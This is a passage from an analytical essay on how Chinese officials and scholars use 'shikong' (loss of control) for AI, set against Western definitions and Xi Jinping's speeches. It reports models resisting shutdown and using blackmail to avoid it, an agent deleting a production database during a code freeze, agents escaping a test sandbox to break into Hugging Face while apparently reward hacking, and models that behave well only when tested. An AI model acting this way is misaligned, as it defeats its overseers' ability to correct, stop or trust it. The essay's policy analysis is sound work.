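The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the government research institute where Hu Naying works, uses the term shikong more carefully than kekong. Its January 2026 report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research report on AI safety governance"), lists models misjudging situations, value alignment failing, and "even" (甚至) technical loss of control as problems that go beyond traditional software flaws. The word "even" makes shikong the most serious item on the list, so a misjudgement alone presumably doesn't count as shikong.

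Kekong (可控, "controllable") is a broad term. Under one heading about keeping AI safe and controllable (安全可控), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) discusses both invented facts and refusals to shut down. In its own tests, language models made things up in more than 10% of their outputs, and models that also handle images or sound did so in more than 30%. It also cites experiments by Palisade Research, an American group, in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials, and a separate test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to avoid shutdown through blackmail 84% of the time.

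A Western safety researcher would probably put these findings in separate chapters. For a company that wants to use AI, though, both involve a model doing something its developers can't reliably predict or prevent. The remedies differ. CAICT describes energy companies that make a mine-scheduling system explain its decisions and then check them against safety rules, which should catch many errors that don't involve deception. For deceptive models, it describes tests that hide whether the model is being evaluated, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass an ordinary one.

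### Loss of control as an emergency

China's disaster management system gives officials a practical reason to treat loss of control as an incident. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) explains that officials have used these phases for floods, industrial accidents and epidemics. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

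TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, then applied the four phases to generative AI in a guide it completed in September 2025. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and covers cyberattacks that use AI as well as tampering with models. Framework 2.0, from the same month, calls for a stronger emergency response to prevent the "occurrence and escalation" of shikong incidents (失控事件). The reference to escalation implies that these incidents can start small.

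The four phases suit a malfunction well. Suppose a fault stops a city's driverless taxis. Before the fault, the company tests its software and keeps extra staff on call. When monitoring shows that cars are stopping, the police clear the junctions and engineers shut down the fleet. The company then restarts it and pays compensation. Nobody has to decide whether the software had goals in order to do any of this. Existing chains of command also let officials act quickly, without waiting for scientists to agree on what AI might become.

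Zhang and colleagues take the 2025 plan as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. That is plausible, but listing AI alongside earthquakes shows concern about severe harm, whatever its cause. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that China's current rules mainly target harmful content and security problems.

The emergency-response model is less useful if nobody can recover the system. Recovery assumes that engineers have regained control of the AI or replaced it. If copies are running on machines that nobody can locate, officials won't know when the response is over. Early warning is also harder than for a flood, because an AI system can hide from the people monitoring it. If officials grade incidents by the damage so far, a system that has quietly copied itself might get the lowest grade while it is easiest to stop. Passive loss of control may never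 produce an incident, since people can hand over decisions to AI for years without anything breaking.

In a related criticism, Weng argues that ordinary risk management stops too early. In his view, harm is only one stage of a risk and can set off another, and no remedy fully repairs the damage. Punishing a developer afterwards can't reverse a catastrophic failure. He therefore wants developers to bear lifelong responsibility for the extreme risks of their systems, so that they take more care at the design stage.

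Zhang and colleagues concentrate on the first two phases. They want developers to commit in advance to testing for dangerous capabilities and to taking specified precautions when a model crosses a threshold. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. An official could therefore use the emergency model and still take irreversible escape seriously, but nearly all the useful work would have to happen before the response phase. The approach isn't uniquely Chinese, since Somani and colleagues at RAND also treat loss of control as a matter for emergency planners.

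### Three events under the same definitions

Applying the definitions to the same events shows how much the choice of definition matters. In the first event, which is hypothetical, a faulty update stops a few hundred driverless taxis in a Chinese city. They block traffic for two hours until engineers restart them, and nobody is hurt.

The second is a real case from July 2025. According to Cisco, an AI coding agent deleted a business's live production database during an explicit code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Frost & Sullivan's *侵入式Agent产业治理白皮书* (2026) ("White paper on the governance of invasive agents") reports that OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can take over the programs on a user's computer, also deleted data by mistake and carried out commands without the user's confirmation.

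The deletion during a code freeze illustrates Hu's point that instructing an agent is no substitute for limiting its permissions. According to Geopolitechs, China's 2026 policy on agents tries to make an agent's limits clearer by distinguishing decisions that people must make themselves, decisions they may delegate by giving permission, and decisions an agent may make alone. Under this scheme, an agent that deletes a database without permission has exceeded its authority, whether it made a mistake or worked around the rule.

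In the third event, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely attackers and moved to contain them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

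| Definition | Taxi fleet stalls (hypothetical) | Agent deletes a live database | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No, since the software isn't general-purpose and engineers can restart it | No, since the owner can still stop the agent | Probably not, unless regaining control was extremely costly |
| EU Code of Practice | No, for the same reason | Probably not, because the effects are too small | Probably, since OpenAI failed to direct the agents reliably |
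| California SB 53, incident reports | No | No, since nobody was injured | No, unless someone was injured |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Probably | Yes, the agent acted against instructions | Yes |
| Li's definition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent white paper, "behavioural loss of control" | Yes, if the taxis count as agents | Only if lost data is a physical consequence | Same doubt |
| Framework 2.0, escape scenario | No | No | In part: the agents reached outside systems, but weren't competing with humans for control |
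| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Accident | Probably an accident | Probably shikong |

The broad definitions include all three events, and the strictest include none. The language a definition is written in is a poor guide to how broad it is. A proposed American bill agrees with the Chinese lawyer's definition in every column, while Framework 2.0's escape scenario is nearly as strict as the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The white paper gives the strangest result, because it most clearly includes the stalled taxis.

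The definitions disagree more about the Hugging Face case than about the others. It partly fits the escape sense, because the agents got past limits that people had set for them. But METR's account of their motives makes it look more like large-scale reward hacking than an attempt to escape human control. OpenAI also seems to have had little trouble stopping the agents once it knew they were responsible, though it took a week after the attack to find out. An engineer could reasonably call the case a serious misalignment failure, while a security officer at Hugging Face could simply call it a break-in.

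### How Chinese sources described the 2026 incidents

Chinese official comment on the Hugging Face intrusion appears to be sparse. It does use shikong, though often with some distance. A headline in *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a national engineering centre for the security of industrial control systems, says that OpenAI itself revealed that its AI model went "失控", broke out of its sandbox and intruded into Hugging Face. The digest puts the word in quotation marks, as Zheng Youde does in his headline. The editors may have done so because they were repeating somebody else's term, or because they thought it an exaggeration.

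The headline also contains yueyu (越狱), literally "prison break". Chinese AI writers use this word for a "jailbreak", in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions, but in this headline the model itself breaks out. Translating the word as "jailbreak" could make English readers think a person had caused the incident.

The most authoritative comment came on 1 September, when Wang Lihong of the CAC listed five AI risks at a press conference. The first was malfunction, which she did not call shikong. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports her saying that opaque algorithms make faults hard to find and correct, and that even a small change in the input can produce a wrong result. This limits the use of AI where few errors are acceptable.

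The term shikong appears in her second risk. The Chinese summary in 钛媒体's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) says that leaps in model capability have overturned traditional ideas of security and that "extreme shikong risks" (极端失控风险) are emerging. According to Global Times, she cited the recent sandbox breakouts at several technology giants as evidence.

This is good evidence that a senior regulator can separate the malfunction and escape senses of shikong, but weaker evidence that the word always means escape at the CAC. "Extreme" could describe either the risk or the loss of control. If it describes the loss of control, Wang may also recognise milder kinds, perhaps including the "operational loss of control" in the CAC's policy on agents.

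Wang blamed the incidents on the models' growing abilities and did not name the companies. It would have been hard for her to blame only American companies, since a model from the Chinese company Moonshot had escaped from a British sandbox the month before. Hu, too, treated the incidents as a general problem with how developers train and supervise agents.

Wang criticised the United States separately, without naming it, under her fifth risk, "technological hegemony". She said that some countries use export controls to block supply chains and publish misleading test reports to discredit other countries' AI. She didn't say that hegemony had caused the models to break out. But Chinese officials could repeat her complaint about test reports if a foreign laboratory says that a Chinese model has misbehaved.

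China's planned mandatory standard for agent safety probably wasn't a response to the intrusion, though the incident may have made the need for one seem more urgent. The following week's issue of the digest lists the project's formal approval under 28 July, only eight days after OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was more direct about the United States in his September essay. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* reports that he named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new phase in which attackers can automate the search for software flaws. He worried that hostile people would use such models to attack China's critical infrastructure, and a model used this way would be working as its user intended.

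None of Chen's six headings is loss of control. He discusses faults under the fifth, on social governance, where he mentions opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions for which it is hard to hold anyone responsible, as ET Net's *國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰* (2026) reports. He was writing two months after AI agents had broken into another company's systems, and the first risk he listed was that hostile forces would use AI to spread political rumours.

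## Social disorder and threats to political authority

Chen's list fits a sceptical reading of Chinese warnings about AI. On this reading, officials who warn of losing control mean that the Communist Party might lose control, and they talk about runaway machines because it is a respectable way to discuss rumours, unemployment and unruly companies.

The sceptic has some good evidence. Sheehan and Singer say the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far has been to control politically sensitive content, with data privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. The Party also describes its hold on ideology as a kind of control. Wang Jin, in *新技术变革下意识形态治理研究* ("Ideological governance amid new technological change"), quotes the Party's formula that the powers to lead, to manage and to set the terms of debate must stay "firmly in hand".

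But this is evidence about what the Party fears, and the sceptic is also making a claim about what shikong means. The Party could fear both runaway AI and social disorder without using the same word for them. To show that shikong has the disorder sense in official writing, the sceptic needs texts about AI that use it to describe society, public opinion or political authority as out of control. A warning that runaway AI could cause riots isn't enough, because there the AI is out of control and the riots are only a result.

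### Information the state cannot manage

The strongest evidence of fear concerns information. By the early 2020s, algorithms on apps such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, chose what hundreds of millions of people watched and read. Personalised feeds could push aside the top stories that officials had approved. According to Singer and Sheehan, the CAC responded with 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms that required companies to promote "positive energy" and socialist values, and to give users some say over personalisation. Its deepfake rules of January 2023 required labels on synthetic content and real-name registration.

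Under China's rules on recommendation algorithms, platforms added a way to turn recommendations off, but a duty to "actively transmit positive energy" was too vague to enforce. The rules also created a register of algorithms to supervise news feeds, and regulators later adapted it for generative AI, including chatbots.

In Arcesati and Creemers' *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University says that influence on public opinion worried China's leaders long before chatbots, "since at least 1989", the year of the Tiananmen protests. He and Arcesati were commenting on several Chinese texts, including Huang and Yao's *A Reshaped World?*, which warns that Western countries will manipulate opinion and wage "cognitive warfare" against China. Arcesati points out that Western writers have similar worries about Beijing. Both worries are about chatbots that a foreign rival controls,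 so neither involves losing control of the AI itself.

Official texts on this danger generally don't call it shikong. In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (全球人工智能治理倡议) of 2023, the Chinese government opposed using a lead in AI to manipulate opinion, spread false information or interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". Three points later, it asked developers to make AI more explainable and predictable and to keep it under human control at all times. The initiative presents manipulation as something one country does to another and human control as the developers' job, and it doesn't use shikong for either.

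Chen's essay is a harder test because it states the political danger very plainly. In the passages quoted in United Daily News' *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅* (2026), he writes that hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, which directly threatens China's political system and ideology. His first remedy is the Party's overall leadership, including its management of the internet and of data. Both the problem and the remedy concern Party control, yet *shikong* doesn't appear in any of these passages.

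Chinese scholars of propaganda and public opinion also tend to use words other than shikong (失控, "loss of control"), at least in their abstracts. Huang and Yao (2024), in *"再塑造"与"高风险"* ("'Reshaping' and 'high risk'"), expect generative AI to make public opinion "more chaotic" and harder to govern. Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan, in *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理* ("How AI affects political security"), describe failures of gatekeeping (把关失灵). The clearest example is *人工智能时代主流意识形态传播中的风险及其化解路径* ("Risks in spreading mainstream ideology in the AI era"), whose abstract lists five dangers to official ideology, including the loss of its voice, credibility and effect. All five terms begin with shi (失, "to lose"), as shikong does, but shikong is not among them.

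Guo Jianan (2026), in *生成式人工智能的内容安全风险* ("Content security risks of generative AI"), comes closer by attributing such risks partly to the "uncontrollability" (不可控性) of the generating process. But the term here means that nobody can fully control how a model produces its text, so this is loss of control in the malfunction sense, with political consequences.

### Jobs, dependence and the "traditional social order"

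AI could also disrupt society in ways that don't involve rumours. Both frameworks list challenges to the traditional social order. According to Sheehan and Singer, Framework 2.0 adds that AI reduces the value of labour and that relying on it could erode people's ability to learn and do research independently.

The Party has reasons to take this seriously. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure. Months earlier, people had protested against Covid lockdowns and a failing economy, and Singer and Sheehan think the protests revealed weaknesses in social stability. Officials who remember those protests may well fear unemployed graduates more than software that copies itself. Still, both frameworks list these social effects separately from AI escaping human control.

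The political scientist Zheng Yongnian (2025), in *人工智能时代的社会秩序* ("Social order in the age of artificial intelligence"), fears that people who overuse AI will damage their own intelligence. He calls the condition 人工智残, a pun on the Chinese for "artificial intelligence" that means roughly "artificial mental disability". It could produce a "shepherded society", in which a few companies hold the technology, its users are scattered, and AI is the sheepdog. Zheng attributes this to misuse (*lanyong*). He wants the government to take the central role in restoring order, partly through more online monitoring and intelligence gathering, though some users might see this as replacing one form of control with another.

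The sceptic's best recent support is an essay in Qiushi, the Party's main theory journal. It led Arcesati to suggest in the DigiChina forum that the Party might be widening its idea of human control. She doesn't name the essay, but it is very probably *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026) ("Let technology forever remain a tool of humans") by Wen Ping, a pen name used for commentaries. The journal and theme match, although Qiushi dates Wen Ping's essay 15 July, two days before the Shanghai conference opened, while Arcesati dates the one she discusses to the day before Xi spoke.

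Wen criticizes the idea that algorithms can and should run business, society and institutions. Wen traces this idea to a Western habit of measuring everything by efficiency, and responds with Marx's view that machines extend human powers and should not dominate people. Wen worries that people may stop using their own judgement and submit to an algorithm's output, that their work may shrink to labelling data for machines, and that they may start to think of friendship in terms of what they put in and get out.

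Wen writes that the "deeper danger" is that AI will decide who gets information, resources and opportunities while ordinary people "can neither understand nor question its operating logic". For example, a job applicant might receive a rejection that neither she nor the personnel office can explain, even though the software has not malfunctioned and would stop if someone told it to. Wen calls the general problem the dissolution of human subjectivity (主体性消解), meaning that people are no longer the ones who think and choose. As remedies, Wen proposes laws, ethics reviews, corporate liability and better public understanding of AI.

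The word shikong doesn't appear in the essay. Arcesati is probably right that Wen has a broad idea of what people should keep control of, but Wen doesn't apply the term "loss of control" to it.

Nine days later, Qiushi's website ran Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It uses shikong repeatedly, each time for AI getting out of control. Zhong explains the danger with Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an AI told only to make paper clips uses up the earth to make them, and cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI gets completely out of control. Zhong also has a political purpose, calling the incident proof of what happens when America leaves AI to the market, but this doesn't give shikong a political meaning.

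Zhejiang Propaganda (浙江宣传) discusses both social disorder and loss of control of AI in a commentary of 30 July 2026, *当AI几乎无所不能，人该如何自处* ("When AI can do almost anything, what are people to do with themselves?"). Its examples of disorder include a television drama whose crude AI-made title sequence disgusted viewers, and a shopper who faked pictures of rotten fruit to claim refunds on 60 durians and five boxes of cherries. The commentary calls such things luanxiang (乱象), "chaotic phenomena", and shixu, "disorder". It says these are mostly cases of people using AI to do wrong, whereas the Hugging Face intrusion sounded the alarm about "AI shikong" (AI失控), or loss of control. It later asks how reason can grow when algorithms sweep public opinion along, but does not call opinion shikong either. Propaganda officials manage public opinion, so if they used shikong mainly for unruly opinion, this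 article would have been a natural place to do so.

### Companies and technology beyond the Party's reach

Between 2020 and 2022, Chinese authorities halted the stock market listing of the financial technology company Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in the United States. State bodies took board seats at some companies. Singer and Sheehan describe this as the Party reasserting its power over the industry. These actions are good evidence that the Party dislikes companies it cannot direct, but the charges concerned monopoly and cybersecurity rather than AI systems disobeying instructions.

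In *生成式人工智能虚假信息的舆论生态挑战与治理进路* ("Generative AI disinformation and the governance of public opinion"), Zhang Wenxiang (2025) of Zhejiang University applies the same worry to AI. Zhang argues that the government has too little control over online information and has to rely on platforms to police it, which lets the companies that own the models decide what people see. He writes that private power takes public power hostage (挟持) and that public power "fails" (失灵). A Western critic of Silicon Valley might make a similar argument about the US government.

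Technology can also leave the Party's control by crossing a border. United Daily News' *中國國安部長：AI有影響中國政治安全及洩密風險* reports Chen's complaint that Chinese users enter sensitive material into foreign AI products, causing large-scale data leaks abroad. The report's word for this is "leakage" (外洩), although shikong would also be grammatical in Chinese. Arcesati finds it unclear whether the possible restrictions on Chinese open-source models reflect Beijing's worry about misaligned systems or about rivals obtaining Chinese know-how.

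The Party also appears to tolerate a good deal of AI outside its authority. Once a Chinese company releases a model's weights, anyone can run the model, including a foreign army or a dissident in exile, and Beijing cannot recall it. Yet the 2023 initiative encourages countries to open-source AI technology, and Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that Xi repeated China's commitment to open source in July. She thinks the motive is to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. This policy suggests that Chinese leaders do not regard every model beyond their reach as a loss of control.

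### When public opinion itself is shikong

Zhang Wenxiang's article is the clearest of the few texts on AI that pass the sceptic's test. It says that generative AI changes public opinion by arming people with false information, detaching local disputes from the places where they began, and making the "object of public opinion" shikonghua (失控化), roughly "out-of-control-ised". The journal's English abstract uses "decontrol" for this term.

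The object of public opinion is whatever people are talking about, such as a factory explosion. Zhang says that platforms used to decide through their algorithms how much of such an event the public saw. Now users who share a grievance can act together like a hunting pack. They fill a chatbot's conversations with their own version of the explosion until it repeats that version to others, which Zhang calls "data hunting" (数据围猎). He probably overestimates how easily users can do this, because a chatbot doesn't normally carry what one person tells it into conversations with others. But "loss of control" here plainly refers to public debate.

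Even this case supports the sceptic's view less than it seems to. In Zhang's account, the platforms and their investors lose control. He adds that the manipulation might worsen the model's errors until it breaks away from human control altogether, so the disorder and escape senses both appear in a single paragraph. He wants officials to screen training data and monitor opinion, but he also compares the government to the top shoot of a plant that stunts the side buds, and tells it to be more tolerant of what people post.

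Weng uses *jishu shikong* ("technological loss of control") for the fear that ChatGPT might spread foreign ideology. This is a looser example of the political sense of "loss of control", because the harm is political but the technology is still what is out of control.

| Text | Danger | Word for it | What is shikong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global AI Governance Initiative* | Foreign manipulation of opinion and social order | "manipulate" (操纵) | Nothing |
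| Chen's essay, as United Daily News quotes it | Political rumours, "opinion war" | Threat to "political security" (政治安全) | Nothing |
| Wen | People giving up their judgement | "dissolution of subjectivity" (主体性消解) | Nothing |
| Zhong | Agents breaking out of a test | shikong | AI |
| Zhejiang Propaganda | Fakes and shoddy content | luanxiang, shixu | AI, but only in the Hugging Face case and warnings like it |
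| Weng's review | Foreign chatbots spreading ideology | jishu shikong | Technology |
| Zhang Wenxiang | Users steering public debate with false information | shikonghua | The object of public opinion |

On present evidence, the Party clearly fears disorder, but its writers usually use terms other than "loss of control" to describe it. Tact is probably part of the reason, since saying that public opinion is out of control admits that somebody failed to control it, and ministries don't want to put that in writing. But a warning about the future admits no failure, and Chen had foreign enemies to blame. A handful of texts can't establish how a whole bureaucracy talks, and a more candid internal document might change this conclusion.

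### Where the two fears coincide

The sceptic can draw a better argument from Sheehan and Singer's remark that AI escaping human control would also escape the Party's control. The argument doesn't depend on what shikong means. An official could use the word exactly as an English-speaking safety researcher would, for a system that nobody can stop, and still care mainly because the Party couldn't stop it either.

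The two fears can also be linked, with an AI that is out of control causing social disorder. In CCTV News' *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026) ("Facing AI 'overstepping', how can countries guard the boundary together?"), Liu Dian of Fudan University says that agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could in theory reach police and traffic systems, and that an attack on the traffic lights would throw the whole city's traffic into disorder. He adds that this isn't an immediate risk. The programme uses shikong for the AI, while Liu says the traffic order would be "disrupted" (扰乱), although a city official would face both as a single emergency.

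When both fears lead to the same policy, it makes little practical difference which one motivates an official. He will want a power company to be able to shut down a rogue AI agent whether he fears for humanity or for the Party's reputation for providing reliable electricity. The two fears lead to different policies when a foreign party controls the shutdown switch.

An official's motives also affect what they notice. One who mainly wants to protect the Party's authority may react quickly to an AI agent that posts political rumours, which China's content rules were designed to address, and slowly to one that copies itself without posting anything.

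### Whose judgement should people keep?

Wen's worry about people surrendering their judgement closely resembles Western concerns, including what English-language writers call passive loss of control. In a blog post, *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*, Pettersen (2026) reports that Eric Horvitz and Robert West warned in the journal Science that time is running out to keep AI intelligible to people. The risk, as Pettersen summarises it, is that people will depend on systems they neither understand nor effectively govern, which is almost the same as what Wen writes about the public and its algorithms.

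*The future should not be AI-driven, but human-driven* (Grunwald, 2026) is even closer to Wen's argument, apart from the quotations from Confucius. Grunwald, who heads the office that assesses technology for Germany's parliament, argues that people used to be the subjects and technology the object, but that people are increasingly becoming the objects of decisions by AI systems. The piece appeared in a Fudan University series on the Shanghai conference, so it is evidence that a Chinese institution welcomes this argument from a German, but perhaps weaker evidence that the argument is common in Germany.

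Arcesati contrasts the Party's broader idea of human control with Western debates that emphasise existential risk from superintelligence. The contrast in emphasis is fair, but concern for human judgement isn't distinctively Chinese. Some remedies also overlap. Horvitz and West would presumably not object to Wen's aims, which are AI systems that are traceable and explainable, with someone accountable for them, and a public that can see through algorithmic recommendations.

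The disagreement begins with who should hold control. Wen describes harm to ordinary citizens who can't question an algorithm, but doesn't propose letting them vote on it or sue the agency that uses it. Wen calls for better "top-level institutional design", which in China is work for the leadership. Zheng gives the government the central role more openly. If a city hands its welfare decisions to an AI system that officials can inspect and override, the Party has kept control, even if the people who depend on the payments have less say than before. A Western writer on the gradual loss of human influence might see this loss of say as what needs to be prevented.

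Cugurullo, an Italian geographer in Dublin, makes this objection in general terms in *人工智能的隐晦政治* ("The obscure politics of artificial intelligence"), which a Chinese university journal published in translation in 2026. He rejects what the translation calls the "AI shikong thesis" (人工智能失控论), the claim that increasingly powerful systems are escaping human control. He argues that humans haven't lost control of AI, because a few powerful interests control how it is made and spread, through undemocratic decisions. He thinks citizens should be able to steer its development or stop it from the start. A Chinese editor could read this as Marxist criticism of American companies, but the argument would also apply to a ruling party.

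Chinese writers on human subjectivity are sometimes concerned with particular groups of people. In *人工智能时代思想政治教育主体性问题探究* ("Subjectivity in ideological and political education in the AI era"), Su Ye and Qi Shengqing (2026) worry that machines are taking over the roles of teachers and students in the political classes that Chinese universities require. They want to raise the teacher's standing and make students more active. A student who asks a chatbot whether her teacher's account of history is true may be using her own judgement more, while her teacher loses some of the authority that Su and Qi want to protect.

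## What Xi Jinping has said, and how it was translated and reported

Xi applies the term shikong to technology in two of his published speeches, both from 2026. In the table, English in quotation marks comes from a published translation, and the other English is a literal gloss.

| Occasion | Published text | Key phrase | What is out of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025, Politburo session on AI | Summary | "safety, reliability, and controllability" | No mention of loss of control |
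| 30 January 2026, Politburo session on future industries | Summary | 防范相关风险, "guard against related risks" | No shikong |
| The same speech | Full text | 技术失控, technology shikong | Technology of an unstated kind |
| 8 July 2026, national science and technology conference | Full text | 安全可控, safe and controllable | No shikong |
| 17 July 2026, World AI Conference | Summary | 始终处于人类控制之下, always under human control | No shikong |
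| The same speech | Full text | 防范失控的措施, "measures to forestall loss of control" | Not stated |

### Two Politburo sessions and a science conference

In April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. CSET translated the state news agency's summary as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xi said that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He asked for faster work on laws, for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. The translation doesn't mention loss of control.

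"Controllable" has a second meaning in that summary. Xi also wanted China to build an "autonomously controllable" base of AI software and hardware. CSET uses "autonomously controllable" to translate zizhu kekong, the set phrase for independence from foreign technology.

The January 2026 session was about future industries. The state news agency published a summary the next day, which CSIS, a Washington research institute, published in Chinese and English as *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026). In the summary, Xi only tells officials to "guard against related risks". Months later, Qiushi printed the whole speech, which had a longer version of that sentence. In it, Xi asked officials to build systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response and to prepare for "new types of risk", including technology shikong, the breakdown of ethics and the abuse of data.

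He had already listed the industries he meant: quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, "embodied intelligence" (AI in robots and other machines) and sixth-generation mobile networks. An engineered microbe that spreads from a factory into a river would count as technology shikong in this speech, and so might a brain implant that sends the wrong signals. The phrase covers AI, but quoting it as a warning about AI narrows its meaning.

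Governance was also the last of his five points. Its stated aim was to give industry enough freedom to be lively while managing it well, to create a good environment for innovation. Xi was telling officials how to promote new industries, and loss of control was one of the things that could undermine that effort.

The phrase "technology shikong" may have come from the Politburo's briefing. According to CSIS, Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology gave the introductory lecture. The academy, a government institute, also warned of technology shikong in a report that month. But other Chinese writers had used the phrase before, so the overlap is only weak evidence that it came from the briefing.

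The difference between the two January texts limits what can be concluded about April 2025. Arcesati notes in the DigiChina forum that outsiders had seen only summaries of Xi's richest speeches on AI, which he gave at Politburo sessions. The January summary left out shikong, so the April one may have done so too. The January speech is the earliest known case of Xi using the word about technology, but for the same reason, he may have used it earlier.

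Xi didn't use shikong in his speech to the national science and technology conference on 8 July. Its absence is better established here because Hubei Daily (2026) printed the full text. Xi called AI and other frontier technologies a "double-edged sword" (双刃剑) whose effects were becoming more apparent. He wanted technology to be safe and controllable, and asked for ethical standards in AI and the life sciences, better monitoring, warning and emergency response, and stronger protection for key sites and facilities. If shikong had become a fixed slogan by then, this passage would have been an obvious place for it.

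Xi asked for monitoring, warning and emergency response on all four occasions, whether or not he used shikong. He seems to think the state can handle loss of control with the same kind of system it uses for other dangers. That fits the malfunction sense better than the sense of an irreversible escape, although an official who feared an escape would also want early warning.

### The sentence in Shanghai

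Nine days after the science conference, Xi (2026) used shikong once, near the end of his speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*. A close translation of the sentence is: the faster AI technology advances, the more correctly we must fix its direction towards good, the more precisely we must judge how far to regulate it, and the more promptly we must improve the measures that guard against shikong.

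In the Chinese, the speed of AI is the reason for all three demands. The official English links AI's "staggering speed" to the demand about direction, and puts the call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" in a new sentence. The translators also used "constantly" for jishi (及时), which means "promptly" or "in time". This loses the concern with timing, since measures that are constantly refined may still come too late. But jishi is common in official Chinese, and Xi may not have given it much thought.

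Xi did not specify what might get out of control. The sentence's subject is the development of AI technology, so he most likely meant either AI systems or the development of AI as a whole. Development could get out of control even if every AI system obeyed its users. For example, if ten companies each released a new model every week and government testers needed a month to examine one, an official could fairly say that development was out of control. Xi's sentence fits this reading and the escape sense equally well. The disorder sense is less likely because nothing nearby refers to public opinion or social unrest.

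Xi's imagery gives a slight hint of what he meant by loss of control. A little earlier, he compared AI to a qianlima (千里马), a legendary horse that can run a thousand li in a day, and wanted it to run both fast and steadily. He then described AI's speed with the idiom yiri qianli (一日千里), which literally means "a thousand li in one day". The connection is lost in the official translations, "fine steed" and "staggering speed". If Xi still had the horse in mind, he may have meant that AI could escape human control as a bolting horse escapes its rider's, without any hostile intent. But Chinese speakers use the idiom for anything that progresses quickly, so he may not have been thinking of horses when he used it.

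His other sentence about control is much clearer because it specifies who must control what. He asked countries to ensure that AI is "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). An AI that copied itself to avoid deletion would plainly violate this principle, and a ministry that let software make decisions nobody checked arguably would too. The word for "human", renlei (人类), means humanity, and Xi didn't say which members of it should be in charge. A model used by a criminal gang is still literally under human control, which may be why he also asked, in the same sentence, for measures against misuse.

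This is the best evidence in the speech that Xi's idea of control includes keeping people in charge of machines. It is weaker evidence that he expects machines to escape human control, because a leader can require human oversight as a precaution without expecting control to be lost.

He also asked countries to take seriously the neisheng (内生) and yansheng (衍生) risks of AI, translated in the official English as "inherent and secondary". "Secondary" is an unfortunate choice because it can mean "less important", whereas yansheng means that one thing arises from another. The Reuters article on China's preparations for AI escape, as printed in Bangladesh's Prothom Alo, uses "intrinsic and derivative". This makes the link to Framework 2.0 clearer, because the framework's "derivative" class includes the escape scenario. If Xi was using the framework's categories, the risks translated as "secondary"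 would include AI escape.

Chinese audiences heard more about human control than about shikong. The state news agency's same-day summary, *习近平出席2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式并发表主旨讲话* ("Xi Jinping attends the opening of the 2026 World AI Conference and gives the keynote speech") (Wang and Yang, 2026), kept the line about human control and dropped the sentence with shikong. The state broadcaster headlined its video "Xi: Ensure that AI is always under human control". The full text came out the same day, so this wasn't censorship. The editors probably thought the numbered policy points were the news and the later sentence was part of a rhetorical closing.

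### A warning that the speech does not contain

The Indian newspaper Business Standard reported the speech differently. It accurately described Xi's call for human control, early warning and emergency response, but it also attributed to him a call for measures against loss of control and a warning about autonomous AI systems that "could evade human oversight and control".

The published speech contains no such warning in either language. Xi didn't mention autonomous systems or describe AI evading anyone. The closest he came was a question near the beginning about how humans should get along with machines once machines start to think, which he asked alongside questions about ethics and unequal access. He could have added the warning when he spoke, but the newspaper doesn't quote him directly, and the official text makes that unlikely.

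A simpler explanation is that the writer defined "loss of control" for readers using the usual English account of it. The wording is almost the same as the MI5 head's warning in the House of Lords briefing. The account would have been reasonable as a definition, but the word "warning" attributed it to Xi, making it appear that China's president had said he feared the escape sense in particular.

Xi may well fear that AI will escape human control. His officials had published that scenario twice by then, and if he wants AI always under human control, he presumably wouldn't want it to evade oversight. But a diplomat who relied on the newspaper would think Xi had committed himself to a definition, when the speech leaves him free to apply the word to a rogue agent, a faulty power grid controller or an industry that regulators can't keep up with.

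### How specialists read it

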